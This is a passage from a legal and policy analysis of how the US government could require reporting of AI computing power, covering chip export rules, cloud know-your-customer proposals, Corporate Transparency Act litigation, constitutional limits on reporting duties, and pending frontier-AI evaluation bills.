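The rule let data-centre companies avoid applying for a licence for each shipment if they held a broader authorisation. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two kinds. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could obtain a "universal" authorisation and build data centres almost anywhere outside arms-embargoed countries. Companies based in other countries not under an embargo could apply for a "national" authorisation.

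Universal authorisation limited where a company could keep its AI computing power. At least 75% had to be in the United States and close allies, and no more than 7% in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. To show that it met these limits, it would have had to account for its domestic chips as well as its foreign ones.

Suppose an American cloud company had 400,000 H100s, 240,000 of them in the United States. To prove that its domestic share was 60%, it would have had to give the bureau both figures. An export rule could therefore have produced something close to a domestic compute report. But reporting was a condition of permission to build abroad, so a company that built only in the United States would not have had to report anything to the bureau.

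The bureau never collected these figures under the rule. In May 2025, after protests from industry and US partners, it announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally remove it until 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that in the meantime companies were unsure which parts still mattered, because some provisions restated earlier guidance. The bureau abolished the data-centre authorisation at the same time, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

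### Reporting terms for the Gulf and China

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with particular buyers. In May 2025, the United States made deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia for large exports of advanced chips. According to the Mondaq advisory, the deals included strict security and reporting requirements for a select group of users. That November, the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each if they met security and reporting requirements.

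Negotiated terms can be stricter than a general rule because the government can refuse the whole sale. They are also harder for outsiders to assess, because the Export Administration Regulations contain the general reporting rules but not the terms of individual deals.

In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar or weaker chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* gives the limits as a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

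According to PolicyRisk, the licence conditions required an independent American laboratory to test every shipment in the United States and confirm that the chips matched the application. If the buyer planned to rent out the chips, the exporter also had to identify and list the buyer's intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, including users whose parent companies were based there.

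These reports depended on continued sales, because a licence condition gives the government no new information about customers when there are no new shipments. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland, December 2026) reported that Nvidia said on its latest earnings call that it had stopped selling licensed H200 chips.

### Rented chips in third countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) gives 17 November 2023 as the date from which the regulations barred unlicensed exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in China, even if the chips went somewhere else. The regulations did not specify whether this covered renting computing power to a Chinese company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and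 Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly because data centres there could rent them to Chinese companies that were not allowed to buy them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this gap in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. If a foreign data centre starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator may also need a licence. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order that changed the government's terminology.

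The threshold is a combined TPP of more than 12 million, at one data centre or across several that share work. In H100s, this is:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold in the 2024 reporting proposal. The cluster threshold in that proposal was about 100,000 H100s, more than 130 times as many. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new threshold notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule allowed low-volume orders of more than twice that amount without a licence. The bureau can set such a low threshold more easily here than in a general reporting rule because it applies only to computing power for customers from certain countries.

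The rule creates several records and reports:

- **Customer checks.** Exporters should obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping.
- **Monthly reports.** Advanced chips now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments to American-owned companies there are exempt if the supplier sends the bureau detailed product information every month.
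- **Recommendation systems.** A data centre may serve companies from embargoed countries without a licence if it provides computing power only for systems that rank or suggest products or content, but the exporter must report the arrangement.

The monthly reports come closest to regular federal reporting on the computing power of American companies. The bureau may learn how many advanced chips an American cloud company receives in Malaysia each month, but the company can install any number in Virginia without telling the bureau.

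### Whether renting out a chip is an export

Before this rule, the bureau treated cloud computing as outside its authority. In a 2009 opinion, it reasoned that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It also considered that a foreigner who used software on an American server had not received an export, as long as the user could not download the software or obtain other controlled technology.

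The November 2026 rule avoids part of this problem by regulating the chip instead of the service. When a data centre in Malaysia switches from a permitted use to a prohibited one, the bureau calls this an in-country transfer. The 2018 Act supports this reading fairly well, since it defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. The exporter's duty to get a licence before shipping chips to a data centre that will serve prohibited customers also looks secure, because a physical export takes place.

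The legal basis for the rule is weaker for data centres that already served Chinese companies before it was issued. The rule gives them 90 days to obtain a licence, but their use of the chips hasn't changed, and WilmerHale notes that the bureau does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. The bureau also says that some of these arrangements have been unlawful since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable. Those claims are hard to reconcile with the earlier opinions and with the bureau's support for a bill that would give it power over remote access.

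The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a bureau rule that the bureau had not written. The outside authorship probably doesn't invalidate the rule, because the bureau issued it under its own authority, but it suggests that officials disagreed about whether to issue it.

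The argument from in-country transfers fails for chips in the United States, because moving a chip from an American warehouse to a data centre in Virginia is not an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. If a Chinese company then rents the chip over the internet, the reasoning of the 2009 opinion still seems to apply. The company's provider might therefore need a licence for 1,000 H100s in Malaysia but not for 1,000 in Virginia, unless another restriction applied, such as the one on supporting foreign military intelligence.

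### Bills on remote access, location and licences

The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would close much of this gap, but the Senate has not. The bill would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled equipment if the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). It concerns access by foreign persons through a network, so it could cover chips in Virginia as well as Malaysia. It would not cover an American developer using American chips.

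Two other bills are closer to enactment. One, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of exported advanced chips or monitor the inventory. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the version introduced in 2025 would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. That requirement would extend reporting past delivery, when the information in an ordinary licence application is out of date.

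Nvidia and other companies had objected that tracking was untested and might be technically infeasible. Eastland reports that Nvidia has since announced it will require certain cloud customers outside the United States to use Nvidia software that can track the location of processors for government audits. This makes it harder for Nvidia to argue that tracking can't be done, although determined smugglers might still defeat the software.

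The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions to the act on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres. If these provisions become law, they could give the November rule a firmer statutory basis.

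As introduced in the House, the bill would also require the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences. Congress could then block a licence by joint resolution, but the President could veto it. Congress would therefore usually need a two-thirds majority in both houses to stop a sale the President wanted. The notice may matter more than the power to block, since it would give Congress sales information that it can't routinely obtain today.

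The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. It approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote on 26 March, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported. In early December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include both acts in the final version of the annual defence bill, which was the last approval they needed from congressional negotiators. Congress still had to pass the bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

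### The proposed rule for American cloud companies

The January 2024 proposal dealt with American cloud companies and their foreign customers, so it could cover the chips in Virginia that export licensing missed.

The identity checks on foreign cloud customers were based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which requires a national emergency over a threat that comes at least in substantial part from outside the United States. In 2015, President Obama declared such an emergency over malicious cyber activity from abroad. On 19 January 2021, President Trump used that emergency to order the Commerce Department to write identification rules for cloud companies, because foreign hackers were renting American servers for attacks. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a duty to report foreign customers' large AI training runs.

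The proposal combined the two. Each American provider of cloud infrastructure would need a written customer identification programme. The provider would have to verify its foreign customers' identities, collect information such as their addresses and means of payment, and keep the records. It would also have to ensure that foreign resellers of its services did the same. The Institute for Law & AI calls these know-your-customer requirements.

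The provider would also report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model capable of assisting malicious cyber activity. The report would identify the customer, estimate the number of operations in the training run, and give the run's planned start and end dates. The government would thus have learned about the run from the owner of the machines, even if the developer did not cooperate.

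American customers fell outside the duty because IEEPA covers transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. If one California company rented 50,000 chips from another, there would normally be no such interest. The provider would still have had to ask enough questions to establish that its customer was American, but it would not have had to report the customer's training runs.

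The Commerce Department is not known to have issued a final rule, and the proposal has no legal force. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the training reports, but left in place his own 2021 order on customer identification. A new administration could therefore revive the identity checks more easily than the training reports.

Some data centres may check customers anyway. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (October 2026) advised developers of American data centres to establish know-your-customer procedures for tenants and cloud customers. Its summary of growing federal requirements includes foreign investment reviews, a Justice Department data programme and export controls. A company that follows this advice may hold much of the information covered by the 2024 proposal, but it does not have to report regularly to the government.

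### The tariff ruling and the limits of IEEPA

IEEPA has become the usual basis for emergency economic measures. It was the sole or main statute in 65 of 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act, according to a count cited by the Institute for Law & AI. In 2025, President Trump went further and used it to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country.

On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the President's power to "regulate" importation, but the majority concluded that a power to regulate does not necessarily include the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress (Paul Weiss, *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*).

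Chief Justice Roberts also argued that courts should be sceptical when a president relies on an alleged emergency to take over powers reserved for Congress. The three Democratic appointees joined the part of his opinion on the statute's text, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). This gave the textual argument a majority, which the broader argument apparently lacked. The wording of IEEPA is therefore likely to matter more for a future reporting rule than general suspicion of emergency powers.

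That wording favours the cloud proposal. The Act lists investigating and regulating among the President's powers, and lets him require people to "keep a full record" of a covered transaction and to report information about it before, during or after it takes place. The Act does not mention tariffs, so a court could strike down the tariffs and uphold the customer rule without contradicting itself.

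The ruling is a bigger obstacle to extending the duty to domestic customers. An administration might argue, for example, that a foreign investor's small stake in an American AI developer gives a foreign national an interest in every chip the developer rents. Congress's broad phrase "any interest" gives that argument some support, but accepting it would turn a law about foreign dealings into a general power over American AI companies. After *Learning Resources*, a court would probably want clearer language from Congress before recognizing such a power.

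The Act also does not let the President regulate personal communications or the exchange of information and informational materials. In 2020, federal judges relied on these exceptions to block parts of President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. The Institute for Law & AI considers it unclear whether the exceptions cover model weights sent abroad. Renting a processor looks less like exchanging information than publishing a video does, so the customer rule would be easier to defend than a ban on transferring weights.

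An emergency also ends after a year unless the President renews it. Presidents renew most of them routinely, and may use them for purposes far from the original one. Obama declared the 2015 emergency to punish hackers, Trump used it for identity checks on cloud customers, and Biden used it to seek information about AI training.

### Payments for chip licences

The clearest example of export licensing drifting from its original purpose is its use to raise money. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling certain less powerful AI chips to China, in return for export licences. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published a regulation codifying the payment. When President Trump announced the H200 sales in December, he said the government would take 25%.

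Critics objected that the payments had nothing to do with security. A payment to the US Treasury doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese military, and an exporter should not need to pay for permission to sell a harmless one. The prospect of revenue may also give officials a reason, not mentioned in the 2018 Act, to approve a sale.

The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The government can charge exporters for a service, but in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it was based on the cargo's value and did not fairly match the exporters' use of the harbour. A 15% share of revenue has the same problem. The 2018 Act separately prohibits fees for processing licence applications. *Learning Resources* makes it even harder to argue that a power to regulate exports includes a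 power to take a share of the proceeds.

The government could reply that the companies agreed to pay. Their agreement may not resolve the legal problem if they could get a licence only by paying, but it makes a lawsuit less likely, because Nvidia and AMD wanted to sell the chips and had little reason to challenge a deal that let them do so.

The administration used a different structure for the H200. In January 2026, it imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff used the same performance thresholds as the new licence policy. Case-by-case review was available only for chips exported from the United States, and the required tests had to take place there. Nvidia's chips are mainly made in Taiwan, so they had to enter the United States and become subject to the tariff before they could go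 to China.

This version is easier to defend because the Constitution lets Congress tax imports. The tariff also relied on a 1962 trade statute instead of IEEPA, so *Learning Resources* did not remove its legal basis. A challenger could still argue that a tax on goods brought into the country only for testing and re-export is an export tax in substance. The government would answer that the duty is owed on arrival, whatever happens to the chips afterwards.

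## Reporting duties imposed directly by Congress: the Corporate Transparency Act and the AI bills of 2026

Export licences and emergency powers apply only where there is a foreign connection. Congress could avoid that limit by passing a law that directly requires American companies to report their compute use. The best recent test of such a law is the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which does little except require companies to report who owns them. Small businesses argued in several federal courts that Congress had no power to pass it. The government won its main appeal in December 2025, but by then the Treasury had exempted every American company.

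### What companies had to file

Congress found that criminals were using anonymous shell companies to launder money and commit fraud. More than two million corporations and limited liability companies form each year, mostly in states that don't require them to disclose their owners. The Corporate Transparency Act requires companies to name their "beneficial owners", the people who substantially control a company or control at least 25% of it.

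The Eleventh Circuit's *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2025), the main appeal ruling, describes what the Corporate Transparency Act required companies to report. A company had to give the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) each owner's full name, date of birth, address and identity document. It also had to identify whoever applied to form the company. If any of this changed, it had 30 days to file an update. The Act did not require the company to report what it sold or how much it earned.

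The Corporate Transparency Act had 23 exemptions, according to Holland & Knight's *What Happened To FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act?*, including those for banks, insurers, nonprofits and companies with more than 20 employees and more than $5 million in annual sales. The reporting duty therefore fell mainly on small firms, more than 32 million of them. A compute threshold instead applies mainly to large firms, and the Commerce Department expected its 2024 AI proposal to cover at most 15 companies.

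### The Alabama and Texas rulings

The National Small Business Association and Isaac Winkles, who managed property through two small companies, challenged the Act in Alabama. They argued that creating a company is not commerce, because someone can file the papers and then do nothing with the company, and because state law governs the filing.

On 1 March 2024, the federal district court agreed. It rejected the government's arguments that the Act was justified by the commerce power, the taxing power, or Congress's authority over foreign affairs and national security. It reasoned that the Act regulated incorporation, which was not a commercial act, and that the link between incorporation and financial crime was too remote. The Act also had no "jurisdictional element", a clause that limits a law to cases with a connection to interstate commerce. The ruling protected only the plaintiffs, but these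 included the association's more than 65,000 member businesses, according to Mondaq's *CTA Update*.

In a case brought by Texas Top Cop Shop, a firearms retailer, a federal judge in Texas blocked the Act nationwide on 3 December 2024, four weeks before most companies had to file. A panel of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, lifted the injunction on 23 December, finding that the government had made a "strong showing" that it could defend the law (Law360, *Texas Top Cop Shop v. McHenry*). Three days later, a different panel restored the injunction (Casady 2024, *Whiplash*).

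The Supreme Court suspended that injunction on 23 January 2025, but a second nationwide injunction remained in force until 18 February. The Fifth Circuit never decided whether the Act was constitutional. In August 2025, it put the case on hold while the Treasury finished rewriting its rules, according to *Federal Reporting Law Threatens 32 Million Small Business Owners’ Privacy*, a page by the challengers' lawyers at the Center for Individual Rights.

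Delays like this would do more damage to compute reporting than to ownership reporting, because a company's owners may stay the same for years. In the 11 weeks between the first Texas injunction and the return of the reporting duty, a developer with 100,000 H100 chips could train two models above the 2024 reporting threshold.

In June 2025, the Supreme Court restricted nationwide injunctions in *Trump v. CASA*. A judge who blocks a reporting law can now normally block it only for the companies that sued. Under that limit, most of the 32 million small firms covered by the Corporate Transparency Act would still have had to comply with it. The limit would matter much less for a reporting duty that covered 15 companies, because they could all join one lawsuit.

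### *Gonzales v. Raich* and the aggregate test

The appeal depended on a test that the Supreme Court had applied to home-grown cannabis. In 2002, federal agents destroyed six plants at Diane Monson's home in California, where state law allowed medical use. She and another patient, Angel Raich, argued that plants that were never sold and never left the state were not commerce.

The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 against Raich and Monson in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). It asked whether Congress had a rational basis for thinking that home-grown cannabis as a whole affected the national market, not whether Monson's own plants did. The Court had used similar reasoning in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), about a farmer who grew wheat for use on his own farm. Each such farmer buys a little less wheat, and together they can affect the price.

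Courts normally add up effects in this way only when the activity is economic. The gun ban in *Lopez* failed because the activity it covered was not economic. A federal law on gender-motivated violence failed for the same reason in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), even though Congress had found that such violence affected the economy.

On 16 December 2025, the Eleventh Circuit applied the test to company ownership reporting and reversed the Alabama district court. It assumed, without deciding, that incorporation is not commercial. But it concluded that the Act regulates companies after they form, because existing companies must keep their reports up to date and companies formed abroad must also report. The court reasoned that companies exist to pool money and make profits, so a law limiting how secretly they can do business regulates economic activity.

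The judges then reasoned that Congress could rationally conclude that the aggregate effect on commerce was substantial, because it had heard evidence from police organisations and a former FBI official that anonymous companies helped criminals move money. The court also saw nothing new in a reporting duty, since banks already report large cash transactions, political committees report donations and lobbyists report their activities.

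The court rejected two other objections. It held that an economic regulation doesn't need a jurisdictional element. The challengers also cited the 2012 health insurance case, but the court answered that the Corporate Transparency Act does not force anyone into commerce.

### Dormant companies and compute providers

The lawsuit was a facial challenge, which contests a law as a whole rather than its use against one company. A few unusual cases aren't enough to defeat a law in such a challenge. The court left open a later claim by a company that does business in only one state.

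A dormant company would have the best claim. The Act exempts some inactive companies, and the court treated this as evidence that Congress was regulating active businesses. But the exemption covers only companies that existed by 1 January 2020. Someone who formed a company in 2022 and never used it would still have had to report under the original rules. That company's only apparent link to commerce is that it is one of millions that might be misused.

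A compute provider, by contrast, sells processing time to customers in other states, which is interstate commerce even without adding its sales to anyone else's. Its service also travels over the internet, so the government could rely on its power over the channels and instrumentalities of commerce, which it did not do for the Corporate Transparency Act.

A developer that trains a model on its own machines and has not yet sold anything is a harder case, though *Wickard* and *Raich* cover it fairly well. Like the wheat farmer in *Wickard*, the developer supplies itself with something it could have bought. The 29-day run in the earlier example would replace about $139 million of rented computing.

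The finished model also usually serves a national market. Frazier (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, told a House subcommittee that developers can't afford a separate training run for each state. He was arguing that states should leave frontier model development to the federal government. National importance alone does not give Congress the power to act, but his point about training costs supports the claim that a single run can affect commerce across the country.

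A duty to report planned runs raises a further problem, because the Eleventh Circuit noted that the Corporate Transparency Act does not regulate companies based on what they might do later. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal covered activity planned for the next six months. Still, a developer ready to train a model of this size has normally bought or rented the chips already, so it is active in the market when it reports.

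### How the Treasury removed most of the duty

On 21 March 2025, two months after President Trump returned to office, FinCEN issued an interim rule that redefined "reporting company" to mean only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States. These companies no longer had to name their American owners. The rule cut the number of companies covered from more than 32 million to fewer than 30,000, according to figures from a lawsuit described in Land Line's *BOI reporting*.

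The Treasury did this under a clause of the Act that lets its Secretary exempt further groups of companies if their reports would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful to national security and law enforcement. The clause let a new administration remove nearly all of a statutory duty without losing in the Supreme Court or asking Congress to repeal anything.

In August 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* announced a final rule making the exemptions permanent. FinCEN also said it would delete the information Americans had already filed. But the Act itself remains in force, so the exemptions may not last. The government has acknowledged in court that a later administration could withdraw them, according to National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update*.

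The administration also continued to defend the Act's constitutionality. It asked the Supreme Court not to review the Eleventh Circuit's decision, partly because the challengers no longer had to report. On 5 October 2026, the Court declined to hear that case and another brought by the National Federation of Independent Business and others, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*. Refusing to hear a case sets no precedent, so the Eleventh Circuit's ruling binds only the federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia.

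Three weeks later, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to restore the duty. They argue that Congress did not authorise FinCEN to exempt more than 99.9% of the companies that Congress had required to report, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*. That argument looks fairly strong, since a power to make exceptions does not naturally include a power to exempt almost everyone. The states will probably also have to show that losing the reports harms them. Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026) describes the case as serious enough to put the exemptions in doubt.

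FinCEN plans to finish deleting the data by February 2027, and the states have asked the court to stop the deletion while the case continues. If the states win after the data is deleted, companies would have to file again. A compute registry would be harder to rebuild, because developers may no longer have full records of old training runs.

### Fourth Amendment limits on reports

Even when Congress has the power to require reports, the Bill of Rights limits what it can ask for. Apart from the right not to incriminate oneself, the main limits come from the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the First, which protects speech.

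The main precedent on mandatory reports is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Federal rules required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, including the customer's name, address, occupation and social security number. The Supreme Court upheld the duty after considering whether the agency had authority to make the inquiry, whether the demand was too indefinite and whether the information was reasonably relevant. Two justices in the majority warned that a significant extension of the reports would raise difficult constitutional questions.

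The Eleventh Circuit relied on *Shultz* to uphold the ownership reporting requirement. It stressed that the information required was limited and that the duty was uniform, so officials could not single out companies. The Act also restricts who can see the data and requires audits of how the Treasury uses it.

A quarterly form on which every large developer reports its number of chips and the size of its training runs would probably pass this test. The 2024 Commerce proposal would have been easier to challenge, because officials could send each company detailed questions on topics the rule did not list.

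Compute providers' customers have Fourth Amendment rights of their own, but under the third-party doctrine these generally don't protect information that people voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to phone numbers that a suspect had given the phone company by dialling them. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police generally need a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location records, because those records reveal a great deal and people can hardly avoid creating them.

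*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) applies these cases to rented chips. Lu concludes that the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect usage metrics, such as how much computing power a customer bought and when. Providers already keep this information to bill customers and manage their machines. She thinks customers have a much stronger claim to privacy in their encrypted training data and models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer "confidential computing", which protects data from the provider even while a chip is processing it.

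Orin Kerr, a Fourth Amendment scholar, argued in 2001 that encryption can't create a right to privacy, because it resembles writing in code or a foreign language. Lu answers that an encryption key is more like a lock, since outsiders can't deduce it from general knowledge. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. *Carpenter* seems to support her view, although a company that rents thousands of chips has more choice about sharing data than someone carrying a phone.

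A provider that searches its customers' files could also become an agent of the government, and the Fourth Amendment would then apply to the search. Courts have considered when this happens in cases about child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires online companies to report the material they find but does not require them to look for it, so several appeals courts have treated the companies' voluntary scans as private searches. By the same reasoning, Congress could more safely require a provider to report a large training run it already knows about than to inspect every customer's model.

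*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) deals with records that a business keeps on its own premises. A city ordinance required hotels to record their guests' details and show them to any police officer on demand. Owners who refused could go to jail. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection provision 5–4 because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they had to comply. The Court did not question the duty to keep the records.

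The Court recognises an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining, but it refused to add hotels. Cloud computing has a shorter history of close regulation than hotels, so it probably wouldn't qualify either. A know-your-customer law for compute providers should therefore let them challenge a demand for records before they face a penalty. An administrative subpoena would usually be enough, since a company can contest it in court.

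### First Amendment limits on reports

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, so a company can challenge a reporting duty as compelled speech. Courts are more lenient toward requirements to disclose facts in a commercial setting. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no fee" cases to disclose that clients who lost might still owe costs. Such a disclosure must be factual and uncontroversial, and the requirement must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

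Lu thinks that a report of a customer's name, the date of a training run and the amount of compute would meet this standard. *Zauderer* concerned advertising to customers, not confidential reports to an agency. But that difference may help the government, since courts rarely treat ordinary regulatory filings as a free speech problem.

She is more doubtful about subjective assessments. The proposed rule on foreign cloud customers covered models that could assist malicious cyber activity. To decide whether a model was covered, a provider might have to judge what the customer intended and what the model could do. Those judgements may not be "purely factual", and a court could then apply a stricter test.

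A 2024 Ninth Circuit ruling on social media supports this concern. The court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because it thought the law probably compelled companies to give opinions on contested subjects. Whether a model is dangerous is a more technical question than what counts as hate speech, but experts still disagree about it.

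Lu objects most strongly to any rule that would force providers to build a way around their own encryption. She argues that this would compel speech, because courts have treated some computer code as expression and because encryption reflects the providers' public promises about privacy. A similar question arose in 2016, when the FBI demanded that Apple write software to unlock a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the court never fully resolved the issue.

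This part of her argument is less certain than the part about subjective reports. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and a decryption tool that no human sees looks mostly functional. Her Fourth Amendment argument is probably a better defence against such a rule.

She acknowledges that, under her distinction, the figures easiest to collect lawfully, such as operations and dates, reveal less about danger than a model's contents do. Congress could get around the providers' encryption by questioning developers, who can read their own data. Both main Senate bills on frontier models take that approach.

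### Senator Warner's Secure AI Act

In early June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, so the order requires no power to compel developers, and it gives the government no remedy if one declines.

On 21 July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, announced a package of bills that included a mandatory version, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act (S.5061). According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it into interstate or foreign commerce. Developers would have to supply the model's weights and the software needed to run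 it.

The NSA could recommend fixes, but the developer could ignore them. The bill doesn't require government approval, or even a finished test, before release. It would therefore create a reporting duty with a waiting period rather than a licence. Developers would also have to enter each covered model in a public registry run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

A developer that refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for every day the model remained available without the NSA's guidance. Over a year, the minimum fine would total $36.5 million, about a quarter of the training run's $139 million cost. The Attorney General would first have to give the company notice and seven days to comply.

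The phrase "interstate or foreign commerce" gives the bill the jurisdictional element that the ownership law lacked, so a challenge under the commerce power would probably fail. But a company that used a powerful model only inside its own laboratories could argue that it had not put the model into commerce and did not have to report it.

This bill is more vulnerable to a Fourth Amendment challenge than a requirement to report compute use. A full set of model weights is a developer's most valuable secret, and handing it over is much more intrusive than filing the short forms in *Shultz*. The government could answer that it can't test a model without running it. A court might still require that the company have a clear chance to object before the fines start, as in *Patel*, and seven days is not long to get a hearing.

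S.5061 defines the models it covers by capability rather than compute. A model is covered if it performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy or public safety. A board at NIST would design and update the tests. This avoids relying on compute, which is a weak measure of danger, but a developer might not know whether the bill applied until it had trained the model. The government would then learn about the model three weeks before release, after training had ended.

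The board's discretion could also weaken the duty, just as the Treasury's exemption power weakened the ownership law. A later administration might appoint members who set the tests so high that no model qualified. No company would then have to use the registry, even though it would still exist in law.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Mo.) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.) introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It covers AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold the Biden administration used for training runs. Because the bill itself sets the threshold, officials could not keep the duty from applying simply by designing harder tests.

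The bill would require developers to take part in a new evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over materials such as code, training data, model weights and training details. Anyone who deployed a covered system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, ten times the minimum in S.5061.

The bill would use compute to determine who has to take part, but it would not require regular reports on chips or clusters. The department might learn the size of a training run by asking about a particular model. It would not routinely learn how much computing power a company owned or which customers were renting it. A compute provider that trained no models of its own would generally have no duty under either bill.

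Neither bill appears to have become law by December 2026. King & Spalding considered S.5061 unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

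## The Harrison Narcotics Act: record-keeping grounded in a tax

The bills on frontier AI rely on a broad reading of Congress's power over commerce that courts had not yet adopted in 1914. Most lawyers then thought Congress could not regulate medicine or the sale of a drug within a state. Congress still wanted national records of the opium and cocaine trade, so it used its power to tax. The Harrison Narcotics Act charged everyone in the trade a dollar a year and required them to register, use official order forms and keep records. The Supreme Court never struck the Act down, but Treasury officials used it to stop doctors from supplying addicted patients, although its text did not mention such patients.

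### Why Congress used a tax

Shortly after the Civil War, the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on selling certain lamp oils because only the states could make such safety rules. It was much more lenient about taxes. In 1904, it upheld a tax of ten cents a pound on yellow margarine, which looked like butter, while white margarine was taxed at a quarter of a cent. The higher rate was plainly meant to discourage sales of the yellow kind, but the Court held that Congress could choose what to tax and how heavily.

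The United States had also signed an international convention against the narcotics trade at The Hague in 1912. *Harrison Act*, an encyclopedia entry, says that Congress passed the law at the Treasury's request to carry out the convention. The historian David Musto, in *The American Disease* (1973), gives more credit to the State Department, especially to Hamilton Wright, an American delegate at The Hague. Congress described the law as a tax and did not mention the convention in it, which later made it harder for the government to defend the Act as a way of carrying out a treaty.

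### Registration, order forms and records

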